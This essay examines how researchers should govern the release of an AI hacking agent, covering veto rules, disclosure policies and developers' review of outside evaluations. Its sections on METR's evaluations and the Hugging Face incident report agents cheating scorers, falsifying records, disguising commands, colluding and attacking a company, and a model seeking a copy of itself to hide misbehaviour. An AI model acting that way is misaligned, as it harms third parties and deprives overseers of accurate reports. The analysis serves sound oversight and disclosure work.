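The best rule depends on how many proposals are dangerous. If 10 out of 100 are, the majority rule blocks about one safe release and lets through one or two dangerous ones. Requiring four signatures stops more than one additional dangerous release but blocks six or seven more safe ones, or about five for each dangerous release stopped. Going from four signatures to five blocks about 30 more safe releases, or roughly 100 for each additional dangerous release stopped. A team might still accept that tradeoff if a single bad release could cause a catastrophe. For a tool that attacks flaws with existing patches, four out of five seems about right.

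The share of safe releases blocked by mistake rises quickly as more parties hold a veto. If the university team gave a veto to 15 vendors, each with the same 10% chance of a mistaken objection, the vendors would together block 79% of safe releases.

All of these figures hold only if signatories make mistakes independently, and real signatories often make the same ones. Five academics with the same training may all overlook how criminals organise their work, and five people whose careers benefit from publications may all find the same weak argument convincing. Suppose that in 20% of dangerous cases a shared blind spot makes all five miss the danger, and that in the other cases each person independently misses it 12.5% of the time. Each person still misses 30% of dangers overall. But the unanimous panel now lets through 20% of dangerous releases instead of 0.2%, and the majority panel lets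 through 21%. Requiring unanimity adds little protection here because, in most of the cases where the majority panel fails, nobody sees a reason to veto the release.

Shared mistakes also make the majority rule worse at approving safe releases, because three people are more likely to object wrongly together. Their one benefit is that a panel requiring unanimity blocks fewer safe releases when its members wrongly object to the same papers.

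A team can make its signatories somewhat less likely to make the same mistakes by choosing them from different professions and having each write down a view before hearing the others. Two AI reviewers built on one company's model, as at Failure-First, are close to the worst case for shared mistakes.

The figures also hold only if everyone is equally good at spotting danger. Suppose one security expert misses a danger 10% of the time, while four signatories from other fields miss it 60% of the time. A majority vote then lets through 51% of dangerous releases, compared with 10% if the expert decided alone. The other four still contribute knowledge of law or hospitals, but they should not be able to outvote the expert on whether the code works as a weapon. One solution is to give each signatory a veto within their own field and only a right to be consulted outside it.

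### When several teams hold the same finding

Other research groups may reach the university team's result at about the same time, and each will decide for itself whether to publish. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, a harmful step is too likely, because only one of them has to underestimate the harm. In one of their hypothetical examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne variant of HIV. Most want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

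In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, publication has a true value *V**, which is negative if publishing does more harm than good. Each of *N* teams estimates this value with a random error and publishes if its estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, a team wrongly publishes a harmful finding with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V**). The chance that at least one team does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With five teams and a *p* of 10%, that is 41%. With the same numbers, a panel that must agree unanimously wrongly blocks a safe release equally often, because one mistaken member is enough. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse, and give the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example.

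Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. If the teams' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of publishing is −1, the chance of a mistaken publication is already about 50% with four teams. The highest estimate determines whether the work is published, even though the average estimate may be quite accurate. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

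A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. Similarly, a team that wants to publish can assume it is the most optimistic of those who hold the finding and ask whether publication would still look worthwhile. In one version of the model, where true values also follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the only team with the finding should publish if its estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two teams hold the finding and to 1 if four do. Bostrom and colleagues admit that people can seldom put the value of a decision on such a scale. But the general advice, to be more cautious when more people could publish, is easy to follow.

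Talking to the other teams may be enough if they disagree only because they know different things. But a team may not know who else has the finding, and describing it to find out may amount to the disclosure that worries everyone. When the teams can talk and still disagree, Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote that binds them all, including those who still think the decision is wrong. Where a vote is impossible, each team can imagine one and publish only if it expects most of the others to favour publication. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, but nobody would accept it and it would not protect against that person's errors.

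Scientists have sometimes managed to coordinate like this. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing the research.

The unilateralist's curse should also affect each team's voting rule. Suppose five teams hold the same dangerous finding, and each has five signatories with the original error rates. If every team uses a majority rule, at least one of them releases the finding 59% of the time. Requiring four signatures lowers this to 14%, and requiring all five lowers it to about 1%. Mistaken refusals also do less harm to society, since a safe finding stays secret only if all five teams block it, which happens about 1% of the time even with unanimity. The likelihood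 that another team will publish is therefore a reason to worry less about refusing, although it is usually used as an excuse for release. The calculation again assumes independent mistakes, and it leaves out the harm to a team that refuses and loses the credit to a rival.

In the worked case, the curse hardly applies to the main result, which other teams published years ago, but it matters for any new trick in the method. If the university team knows that three other groups found the same trick and kept quiet, their silence is evidence against publishing, but it is very weak evidence if the team only suspects that other groups exist.

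One objection is that people who ignored their colleagues' caution have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, when most others with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear their principle would have improved history overall, but they suggest that successful rebels may be more memorable than harmful ones. They also suggest that earlier scholars were too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone may have helped correct this. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue against the principle.

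Security research, like the rest of modern science, rewards being first, so excessive deference is probably not its main problem. But the history of full disclosure gives the objection some support. Researchers who published against a vendor's wishes sometimes got a flaw fixed that the vendor had ignored, and a vote that included vendors might have kept it secret for years. The effect of requiring a vote therefore depends largely on whether the voters have something to hide.

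### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government faces a similar choice whenever one of its agencies learns of a software flaw that the public does not know about. It can tell the vendor, which makes everyone's systems safer, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, law enforcement or military operations. It decides through the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, where "equities" means the interests at stake. The charter for this process (United States Government, 2017) favours disclosure, so an agency that wants secrecy must demonstrate an overriding interest in using the flaw.

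The Equities Review Board, which makes the decisions, has ten member bodies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. Several benefit from keeping flaws secret, while others mainly have systems or industries to protect. The law firm Wiley points out in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* that private companies have no seat because the review is internal to the government. The flawed product's vendor and users therefore have no say.

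An agency that finds a flaw recommends disclosing or withholding it. Any other agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to agree or disagree. If one disagrees, specialists from the agencies concerned have another seven business days to reach a consensus. If they fail, the case goes to the board, which votes if it can't reach a consensus either. An agency that loses may appeal through the National Security Council's usual process for settling disputes between departments. A single objection therefore delays the decision and brings in more senior people, but does not block it permanently. Every year, the board reviews decisions to withhold a flaw.

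Some flaws don't go through this process because agreements with foreign governments or private companies can restrict what the US government may disclose. A supplier that demands secrecy may therefore rule out disclosure before the board considers anyone's interests. A research charter could have the same gap if a company that funds a project, or gives it early access to a model, can restrict publication by contract.

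The public record of results is limited. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures to vendors or the public in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 concerned flaws that agencies had newly submitted, and 10, or about a quarter, came from reconsidering cases from earlier years. This is good evidence for putting a review date on every refusal. ODNI lists the number of disclosed flaws that vendors are known to have patched as "unknown".

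This was the first such count to become public, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Congress's intelligence committees also receive classified counts of the flaws that agencies submitted and the flaws excluded from review. Without those counts, outsiders can't tell whether the 39 were nearly all of the flaws considered or a small fraction. The university team could easily do better by publishing how many releases its signatories considered, how many they refused and how often somebody overruled them.

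### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse, had to judge two finished papers. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Each group had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

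In December 2011, the board advised both groups to publish their general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It wanted other scientists and health officials to know that such a virus was possible without giving anyone instructions for making it. The same reasoning would let the university team publish its headline result and withhold its code. The board could not force either journal to follow its advice, but in practice the advice delayed the papers while the argument went on.

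The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised versions. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The majority judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse that threatened public health or national security. The board had also heard evidence that knowing the specific mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains in birds. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which could have blocked publication by refusing it. The American board had no such power. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

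Two-thirds of the voters supported Fouchier's paper, which was enough for it to pass, but it would have failed under a rule that required four-fifths or unanimity. It is hard to say which rule would have been right, because the six who voted against the paper may have been right about the risk, even though no attack is known.

The board also saw the papers too late. The viruses already existed and the authors had presented some of their results, so the board's best option was to limit the details. The university team could lessen this problem by asking for sign-off on its plan as well as on the result.

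### Conjecture's policy on hazardous information

Few AI research groups have published their internal rules for approving releases. Anthropic has said that it weighs releases case by case and formally reviews difficult ones. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is much more detailed. Conjecture was an AI safety company that worried about speeding up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the policy, an *infohazard* is information that could hasten that arrival if it spread, such as a method for training models faster.

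Under Conjecture's policy, only named individuals may know about a secret project, members of agreed groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Every project member and the company's "infohazard coordinator" must agree before a secret project becomes private. Before a private project becomes public, every project member must agree and a "strong majority" of trusted people outside the company must approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and named four well-known AI safety researchers as possibilities.

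This combination is sensible. A veto for every project member gives some protection to a junior researcher who sees a danger, but all the members may benefit from publishing, so their agreement is weak evidence of safety. The outsiders have less to gain, and because only a strong majority of them has to agree, one unusually cautious outsider cannot block publication. But Conjecture did not define "strong majority", and two refusals out of five would block publication under a four-fifths threshold but not under a three-fifths one.

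At Conjecture, making something secret was much easier than making it public. Anyone could ask for a new project to start as a secret, and the coordinator had to justify saying no. The coordinator, initially the chief executive Connor Leahy, could also stop a team from telling a new person about a secret, even if the whole team agreed. Three other people were next in line for the role so that requests would not go unanswered. Conjecture wanted a request for secrecy to require "zero social capital", so that nobody would look difficult for making one. The university team should likewise want people to be able to refuse without looking difficult.

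Conjecture's policy was to immediately dismiss anyone who deliberately broke the rules, including senior leaders, and to treat honest mistakes more leniently. The company also asked staff to sign nondisclosure agreements. The coordinator decided whether a leak was deliberate, and if Leahy was the suspect, the next person in line took over. That person was presumably still his colleague, so outside review was important, but the policy made it optional.

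Conjecture also calculated the risk of telling too many people. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%. The same arithmetic applies to sign-off, because signatories need to know what they are approving. If all seven candidates in the worked case saw the code, and each had a 95% chance of keeping it safe, the chance of a leak before anyone had agreed to a release would be 30%. Most could judge from a description and a demonstration, and only the uninvolved colleague needs to read the code.

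The university team could not adopt the policy as written because it covers only information that advances general AI capabilities. It might cover a new way of making agents plan better, but probably not code that breaks into old servers, however much harm that code could do.

Conjecture hoped other organisations would copy its policy. It later said that many had been supportive in conversation but that none had publicly committed to a similar one. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing down, so the policy probably no longer governs any active research, although some of the nondisclosure agreements may still bind former staff. The policy has no rule for who may release a secret once the company has gone. A university project will face the same question much sooner, when the doctoral students graduate and take copies of the code with them.

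## Giving the tested company a say over publication

The company whose model drives the university team's agent can do more than any other stakeholder to limit the agent's misuse, by retraining the model or closing abusers' accounts. It may also have the most to lose from the paper, because customers, regulators and journalists could learn from it that the company's product breaks into computers. If the team asks the company what to leave out, it may be hard to tell an honest answer from a self-serving one, because the details that would help criminals are often also embarrassing to the company.

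The company also controls access to its models. Researchers may want to test a model before its release, or a version without safeguards. They may also want to see its raw reasoning (the text a model writes while working out what to do), which companies often hide from ordinary customers. An *access agreement* sets out what the researchers get and how they may use it, and usually comes with a confidentiality agreement that bars them from sharing what they learn. The company may also ask to review the draft and remove sensitive details, or to approve the whole text, which would let it block the paper.

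The university team can avoid most of this by using a model that anyone can rent. It should run its main test on the public version before accepting any special access, so that the result doesn't depend on anything the company shared in confidence.

### The prompt that OpenAI asked researchers to withhold

Fang and colleagues used a commercial model in 2024, and OpenAI still had some influence over their paper. They showed the company their findings before publication, and it explicitly asked them not to release their prompts to the public. They agreed and defended withholding such details as normal practice, citing the paper that introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model, as an example.

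OpenAI was a sensible company to consult. GPT-4 was the only one of the ten models tested that exploited any of the 15 flaws, so OpenAI could do a lot to limit misuse of the prompt. No single company could do as much today, because many models can now power such an agent.

The paper still disclosed enough for another researcher to rebuild most of the experiment. It reports the results, outlines the method, and identifies all 15 flaws and the software framework. It also estimates that a successful exploit cost $8.80, compared with $25 for a human expert.

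But the missing prompt makes a failed reproduction hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues had this problem with another group's agent, which seemed to perform much worse than theirs. They couldn't tell why, because that group hadn't released the agent's details, but they guessed that the prompt was largely responsible. Someone who rebuilds Fang and colleagues' agent with a new prompt and exploits only half the flaws won't know whether the original result was too high or the new prompt is worse.

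*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the same research group later used teams of agents to exploit previously unknown flaws. This extends the original work but doesn't independently reproduce it. Other researchers could ask for the prompt, though the paper doesn't say who qualifies or when the restriction ends. An end date would have helped, because a prompt written for GPT-4 is probably less dangerous to release now that models have improved, but it is still just as useful for checking the result.

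### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, had much closer access when it evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI's release in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two things an ordinary customer would not have had. One was GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and find many cases of cheating. The other was OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

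OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. In a later online comment, Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted: details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He said the redactions did not affect the conclusions or tone, and he considered the review reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

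METR explained the usual terms more fully that November, in its report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR said both sides informally understood that this review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. It said that it had changed no conclusions because of the review, but that OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

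Some of METR's conclusions depended on confidential information from OpenAI. METR estimated that OpenAI's models would remain below a 20-hour "time horizon" over the next six months, meaning that they would fail at least half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours. It justified this limit partly with the confidential information, so readers had to trust its judgement of evidence they couldn't see. METR also assumed that OpenAI's assurances about the model were true without verifying them.

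An informal understanding is easy for a company to honour when the conclusions are reassuring, as they mostly were in both 2025 reports. GPT-5.6 Sol was a better test of the understanding. Under the same terms, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It also disclosed that OpenAI had seen the model try to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI approved publishing all this, which is fairly good evidence that it was not using its review to remove everything unflattering.

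However, that evidence comes only from reports that OpenAI approved. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model METR is testing, and that they refer to it by a codename. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it means outsiders might never hear of an evaluation that a company had blocked from publication.

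### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating through an improvised message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

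Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free model access. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. At OpenAI's request, these included whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a fair question, since an estimated 30 to 40% of the exercises can't be solved in the intended way, which gave agents a reason to cheat. But the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, where OpenAI probably had more to lose.

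The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and read agents' raw reasoning, but they had to ask OpenAI for data and couldn't search its systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had shut down after the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for broader access, with outside experts able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

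OpenAI did provide more data as the work went on, and the findings changed a good deal.

| Visit in 2026 | Agent transcripts available | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little known about the data to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A clearer account, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Over 90% of message-board activity covered, and evidence that some agents had falsified their own records |

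During the second visit, the investigators searched their transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found only three. Their draft therefore warned that they could be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated the coverage at about 30%, and invited them back to see a more complete set. On that visit they learned that some agents had disguised the commands they were running, which they would have missed if they had published after the second visit.

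Wijk and colleagues got OpenAI to agree at the outset that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work, while OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also gave feedback on the rest of the text, and the researchers made some changes to structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR had reported no change of tone after the reviews of its model evaluations, so OpenAI seems to have had more influence over the wording this time.

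The published report has more than 70 pages and marks many of its redactions. The private version had over 100 extracts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI let the investigators publish only 30, so they paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI cited intellectual property for this limit and for many other redactions, including part of the name one agent used on the message board.

The investigators state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. They designed this statement as a signal. If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides had not agreed on how to describe the gap, the investigators would have had to say so there. This is clever, but readers still have to accept the investigators' view of what was important. For example, the investigators estimate that technical resets wiped out 7.5% of the agents' running time on the message board,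 then say that this overstates the activity lost. Their reasons for this minor point are redacted, so outsiders cannot check it.

### Benefits and costs of developer review

A developer's review can catch errors that outsiders would miss. During the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the results, and METR based its report mainly on data collected after the warning. Review can also remove details that would cause harm. The Hugging Face report leaves out the names of some outside services that the agents used or reached, and readers can understand the attack without them.

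The largest benefit is access. No outsider could have reconstructed the Hugging Face attack from public information, and a company would be foolish to hand over a thousand internal transcripts if the recipients could publish anything in them. The company needs some power to protect its secrets, but it doesn't need the power to block a conclusion or to insist on a correction when it points out an error.

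The delay was modest in this case. The investigators submitted their first draft on 1 August and published on 26 August, and much of the time between went into collecting and analysing better data. A company that disliked a paper could take far longer to review it, especially if the contract set no deadline.

A company's influence on the findings is harder to measure, because researchers may soften their own work before anyone asks them to. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims. Their worry was reasonable, since a harsh report that ended such investigations could leave the public knowing less.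 But it also means that OpenAI could have influenced the wording without requesting any changes.

A company that could withdraw access has this influence even if it never threatens to do so. Some years ago, METR stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments from developers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them made in partnership with companies. The other three cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download many of their models. METR could therefore lose much of its work by falling out with a few companies. It has reduced its financial dependence more than its dependence on access, since it takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

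Readers may also give a company more credit than the terms deserve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described METR and Redwood as independent testing organisations that had released their own analysis. That description is accurate but leaves out who could edit the analysis. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that the law require this of companies that refused.

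That criticism is fair about the terms but somewhat harsh about the resulting report, which contains plenty that OpenAI must have disliked. Readers also know roughly what the company could remove. Still, a future company could accept the same terms and use them much more aggressively.

### Better contract terms

If the model developer offers the university team a version of its model without safeguards in exchange for the right to approve the paper, the team should instead offer a right of review on listed grounds. The company could ask the team to remove trade secrets, confidential information about third parties, and details that would materially help someone carry out an attack. The team would be free to refuse any other change, including one the company suggested because it found the paper embarrassing or disagreed with the conclusions.

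METR used similar terms for its 2026 Frontier Risk Report. It tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave each company a private report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but METR says they had no editorial control. This is better than letting a company approve the whole text, although a company could still weaken a conclusion by blocking publication of the evidence for it. The university team's contract should let it state the conclusion anyway and say that the evidence is confidential.

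Sometimes the conclusion itself would give away a secret, and the company might call something a trade secret when it is merely embarrassing. Someone outside both organisations, bound by the same confidentiality agreement, should settle disputes over what to withhold. A lawyer could decide whether something is a trade secret, but the team would need a security expert to judge whether a detail helps attackers.

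The contract also needs a deadline after which the company can no longer request redactions. Two weeks looks generous for reviewing a text. OpenAI took between one and five days to answer each full draft of the Hugging Face report, which was long, technical and highly sensitive. A tested company may need more time to fix a problem before the public hears about it, but the contract should set a separate disclosure date for that, because otherwise a dispute over wording could delay a warning.

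Every redaction should be marked in the published text, with the reason for it and a sentence on whether it affects the conclusions. This would go further than the Hugging Face report, which states only that its notes mention every important redaction. Readers could also see when a company had made 50 small cuts that each looked harmless. A mark may occasionally reveal too much, for instance that an unnamed hospital was among the victims, so the outside expert should be able to approve vaguer wording.

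Finally, the team should reserve the right to say that the test took place, who reviewed the paper and on what terms. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack obtained most of these rights before they started. They let outsiders see when a paper has been blocked, which gives the company a reason not to block it. A contract can also guarantee access for a fixed period whatever the team finds, but it can't make the company renew the agreement. That is another reason to keep the headline result independent of the agreement.

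### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

Researchers who test a product without a contract have no such terms to negotiate, and some worry that the company will sue. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice's policy has been not to bring criminal charges under the main federal computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy applies less clearly to AI research, particularly to studies of harmful or unexpected behaviour that isn't a conventional security flaw.

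HackerOne, which runs programmes that let companies reward people for reporting flaws, has created a voluntary Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to help fill this gap. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over it. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile showing that they have joined.

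A promise like this binds only the company that makes it. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or another company from suing, although support from the tested company would help in either case. It also doesn't entitle researchers to access, such as to a model's raw reasoning or a version without safeguards. It protects only authorised research, so researchers should check what the company has authorised before starting.

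The safe harbor may also not cover the university team, because it is for people who study flaws in AI systems, and the team uses an AI system to attack flaws in other software. If the paper shows that the model's safeguards failed to stop the agent, the team can argue that it was testing the model too. That argument is weaker for a public release of the code, which lets other people carry out attacks that no company has authorised. The team should get written confirmation from the model developer rather than rely on a banner.

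CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects members of its testing network through applications, commissions their work and may use some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers to do no more than is needed to prove that a flaw exists, and not to disclose it without notice from the company. Anthropic also says there that it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. These provisions are compatible if Anthropic replies promptly, but if it didn't, a researcher could end up waiting indefinitely to publish.

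### The scientists' letter on containment failures

All of these arrangements depend on a company's willingness to invite researchers in or leave them alone. In October 2026, more than 400 scientists responded to several escapes of AI models from test environments by calling for less voluntary arrangements in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the cryptographer Dan Boneh and Jürgen Cito, who worked with Happe on hacking agents.

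The letter's signatories ask organisations to contain models with hacking abilities much more strictly and to keep them disconnected from the internet by default. They also propose an international body that would set standards for safer forms of connection and keep a record of containment failures. Organisations would have to report security incidents involving such failures to this body, and the incidents would eventually become public. The signatories want this so that researchers can learn from mistakes and the organisations responsible are held accountable.

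Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face whether or not it wanted outside investigators. The body could also compare incidents across companies, which no single investigation can do if each company sets the dates and questions for its own. The university team would also have to report if its agent escaped the test network, because the letter covers organisations that test such models as well as those that build them.

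The letter leaves the hardest details open, including how soon "eventually" is, who may redact a report and what happens to a company that fails to file one. A delay is easy to justify while other systems are still vulnerable to the same attack, but much harder to justify once their owners have fixed them. The body would also need the power to demand records, because even a cooperative company may at first hand over a badly incomplete set. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts from a company that had invited them in.

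## Warning defenders before publication

A good contract with the model developer protects the university team's conclusions, but nobody else has been warned, including the hospital with the old server and the other companies whose models could drive the agent. Software security has had a routine for such warnings for decades, and the team would naturally start by copying it.

### The steps for an ordinary flaw

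Suppose the agent gets into a file server on the test network through a flaw that no public database lists. The team first confirms the flaw by repeating the attack on a fresh copy of the software, because the agent's account of what it did may be wrong. It then finds the software's maintainer, perhaps a company or a pair of open-source volunteers, and privately sends them a report with the affected versions, the steps of the attack and a proposed publication date. The maintainer writes a patch, the team checks that it stops the attack, and they publish the details with advice for users.

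A vendor has little reason to hurry over a flaw that nobody else knows about, so the publication date matters a great deal. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, has a *90+30 policy* that gives the vendor 90 days from the report to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for up to 14 more days, and the details then come out on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the 90 days shrink to 7 and the extension to 3.

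If the vendor hasn't released a patch within 90 days of being notified, Project Zero publishes the vulnerability anyway, whether the vendor is still working on a patch or never replied. This can hurt users, because attackers can then learn how to exploit the flaw before there is a patch to install. But without the threat of publication, vendors could ignore the deadline.

A university team has less influence over vendors than Google does. If a vendor doesn't answer, the team can turn to a computer emergency response team (CERT), which passes reports of flaws to people who can act on them. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues) attributes the need for CERTs to cases like a medical device still implanted in patients after its manufacturer has gone out of business.

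Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would also name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without technical details. The resulting record, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, lists 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had closed by 3 November. They closed half of them within 42 days and all but three within 90. Six more had passed the deadline without a fix, and five of those concern Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. The two oldest date from 17 March. A vendor's fix protects users only once it reaches their devices, and for 46 of the 57 closed reports, Project Zero lists the date when the first user's device was protected as "unknown".

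### Where the routine fails

The team can confirm its main finding fairly easily, but no one is responsible for fixing the problem. The best party to warn is probably the company whose model drives the agent. It could adjust its monitoring within days or weeks but may need much longer to retrain the model.

Lent and colleagues point out that a problem may be built into a model so deeply that only expensive retraining removes it. Their example is LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and captions that turned out to contain images of child sexual abuse. Its creators took it offline, but that did not change the models already trained on it. Each company had to decide whether to retrain or accept the risk. Disclosure can still help, because people who know about a risk can decide whether to keep using the model.

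Responsibility for a safeguard bypass is often spread across too many organisations, and not all of them have a channel for reporting one. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers conventional security flaws and directs reports of bypasses to a separate safety address. OpenAI has a bounty programme for abuse and safety risks that are not conventional security flaws, and its staff may move a report between this programme and the security one. According to SecurityBrief UK, however, the programme excludes at least some general bypasses of content rules. A researcher who finds a working bypass could therefore have no clear place to report it.

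One company's rules can also hinder researchers from warning another. In a version of its bounty terms, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw until it gives written permission. If the same bypass works on a competitor's model, the competitor's customers stay exposed while the researcher waits for permission. It would be better to send every affected developer its own report on the same day, and to arrange this before accepting any company's terms.

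Openly available models are harder still, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Lent and colleagues nevertheless recommend a best-effort warning, by email to the model's creators or through the site that hosts it. They also admit that the work doesn't scale. A researcher can run the same attack on 40 models overnight, but then has to talk to each developer separately.

They generally advise contacting affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper, which none of the 80 papers they surveyed did. Researchers who can't coordinate should try to warn others who are affected, decide whether to publish at all, and explain their reasoning. This is good advice, but the timeframe seems to be borrowed from ordinary software. It is more than enough for a company to adjust its monitoring, but may be far too short to retrain a model. Before setting a date, a team should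 ask which of the two the company plans to do.

Lent and colleagues also want researchers to release code where appropriate, because attackers will find time to rebuild an attack but busy defenders won't. If releasing the code isn't appropriate, they want researchers to ask whether publishing the finding is still warranted. Publication is clearly still warranted for the university team's headline result.

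### A central office for dangerous capabilities

After interviewing 66 experts, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that the US government set up one office, the *coordinator*, to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them on before the public learns of them. Such capabilities include helping non-experts make biological weapons, or finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets.

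Those who report are called *finders*, and they include the companies that build the most capable models, outside evaluators such as METR, government testers and independent researchers. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require the companies to report by a deadline and to leave reporting voluntary for everyone else. The university team could report but would not have to. Employees who bypassed their employer to report would get legal protection.

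The coordinator's staff would check that the finder had classified the capability correctly and judge how urgent it was. They would then send the report to the right *defenders*, people who can reduce the harm, such as government agencies, AI companies or firms that make DNA to order. For each kind of risk, a working group under a lead agency would verify the threat and plan a response. The coordinator would handle anything that fitted no agency, such as a model that could copy itself. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that 15 staff with about $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

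They illustrate the process with an invented case. Partway through training, a company discovers that its model can break into critical infrastructure by itself. It tells the coordinator, who passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. The company tightens security around the model, and federal agencies then use it to find flaws in one sector after another so that the owners can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, and its attacks achieve very little.

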